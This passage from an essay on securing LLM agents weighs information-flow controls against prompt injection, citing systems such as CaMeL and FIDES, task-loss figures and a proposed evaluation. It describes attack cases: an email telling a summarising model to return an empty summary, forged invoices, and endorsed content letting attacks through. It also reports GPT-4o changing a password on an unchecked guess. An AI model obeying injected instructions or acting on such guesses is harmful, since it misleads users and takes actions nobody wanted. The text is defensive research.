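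One approach is to estimate which inputs affected a call and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) does this with small open models, and none of 34 attack calls got past its policy. However, 34 calls are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 8%, and estimation brings back some of the uncertainty that labels were supposed to remove. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and, when a check blocks a call, uses software to look for a permitted way to continue. This gives up less security, but it doesn't help when every useful alternative is forbidden.

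### Whether strong guarantees are practical

Supporters argue that the loss in task performance is already acceptable or soon will be. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at comparable task performance, and Costa and colleagues call the loss with FIDES modest. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger models handle the restrictions better. Zhou and colleagues add that even a check with many false alarms can save work, because any call it passes is safe under the policy and a person needs to review only the calls it blocks.

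Doubts remain about using these policies for open-ended work. Zhou and colleagues' agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks under attack when policies were enabled, because the policies also blocked legitimate actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation, which an integrity rule forbids. Choi and colleagues consider detailed data policies effective but difficult to write for the range of tools agents use, and they know of no practical way to generate such policies accurately.

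Both sides are partly right, because they have different work in mind. Labels suit tasks whose steps someone can plan from the request, such as sending a summary to a named colleague. They also suit the invoice agent's emails, because the company can say in advance who may see which prices. For an assistant whose next step depends on what it reads, current systems either block much of the work or rely on endorsements, each of which can let forged content through.

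A fair test would run the same model on several months of a company's real tasks, with and without information-flow control. Staff would write the labels and policies beforehand, without seeing the attacks, and maintain them as the company added tools. Attackers would know the policies and could refine their attempts. The test should count successful attacks, completed tasks, hours spent on policies, and approvals requested. The supporters would be right if the restricted agent finished nearly as much work as the unrestricted one and asked for few enough approvals that people read them. The doubters would be right if staff kept endorsing more data to get the work done, until attacks succeeded again.

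### What no access rule can judge

Even perfect enforcement doesn't guarantee that a permitted answer is true. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises emails for a colleague. One email could instruct the reading model to return an empty summary. The agent would then send that summary to the right person, with the right labels, and the colleague would believe there was no news.

An agent can also misjudge a situation when no attacker is involved. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large payment, guessed that it was suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. No policy blocked the change, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

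Other safeguards have to cover these cases. The company can require answers to link to the original documents and have someone check a random sample of answers against them. A rule can cap the price of a purchase, but it can't determine whether the company needs 200 new chairs. The manager whose budget pays for them can judge that, and using a supplier that accepts returns reduces the cost of a mistake. Classifiers and human reviewers can look for requests that make no sense in context, although both miss many of them.

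An older accounting check would catch the forged invoice. Accountants compare each invoice with the order and with a record of what arrived, which warehouse staff make by counting the goods as they unload them. The payment tool can refuse any invoice without such a record, and neither the supplier nor the agent can edit the record. A consultant delivers no goods to count, so the person who asked for the advice has to confirm that it came.
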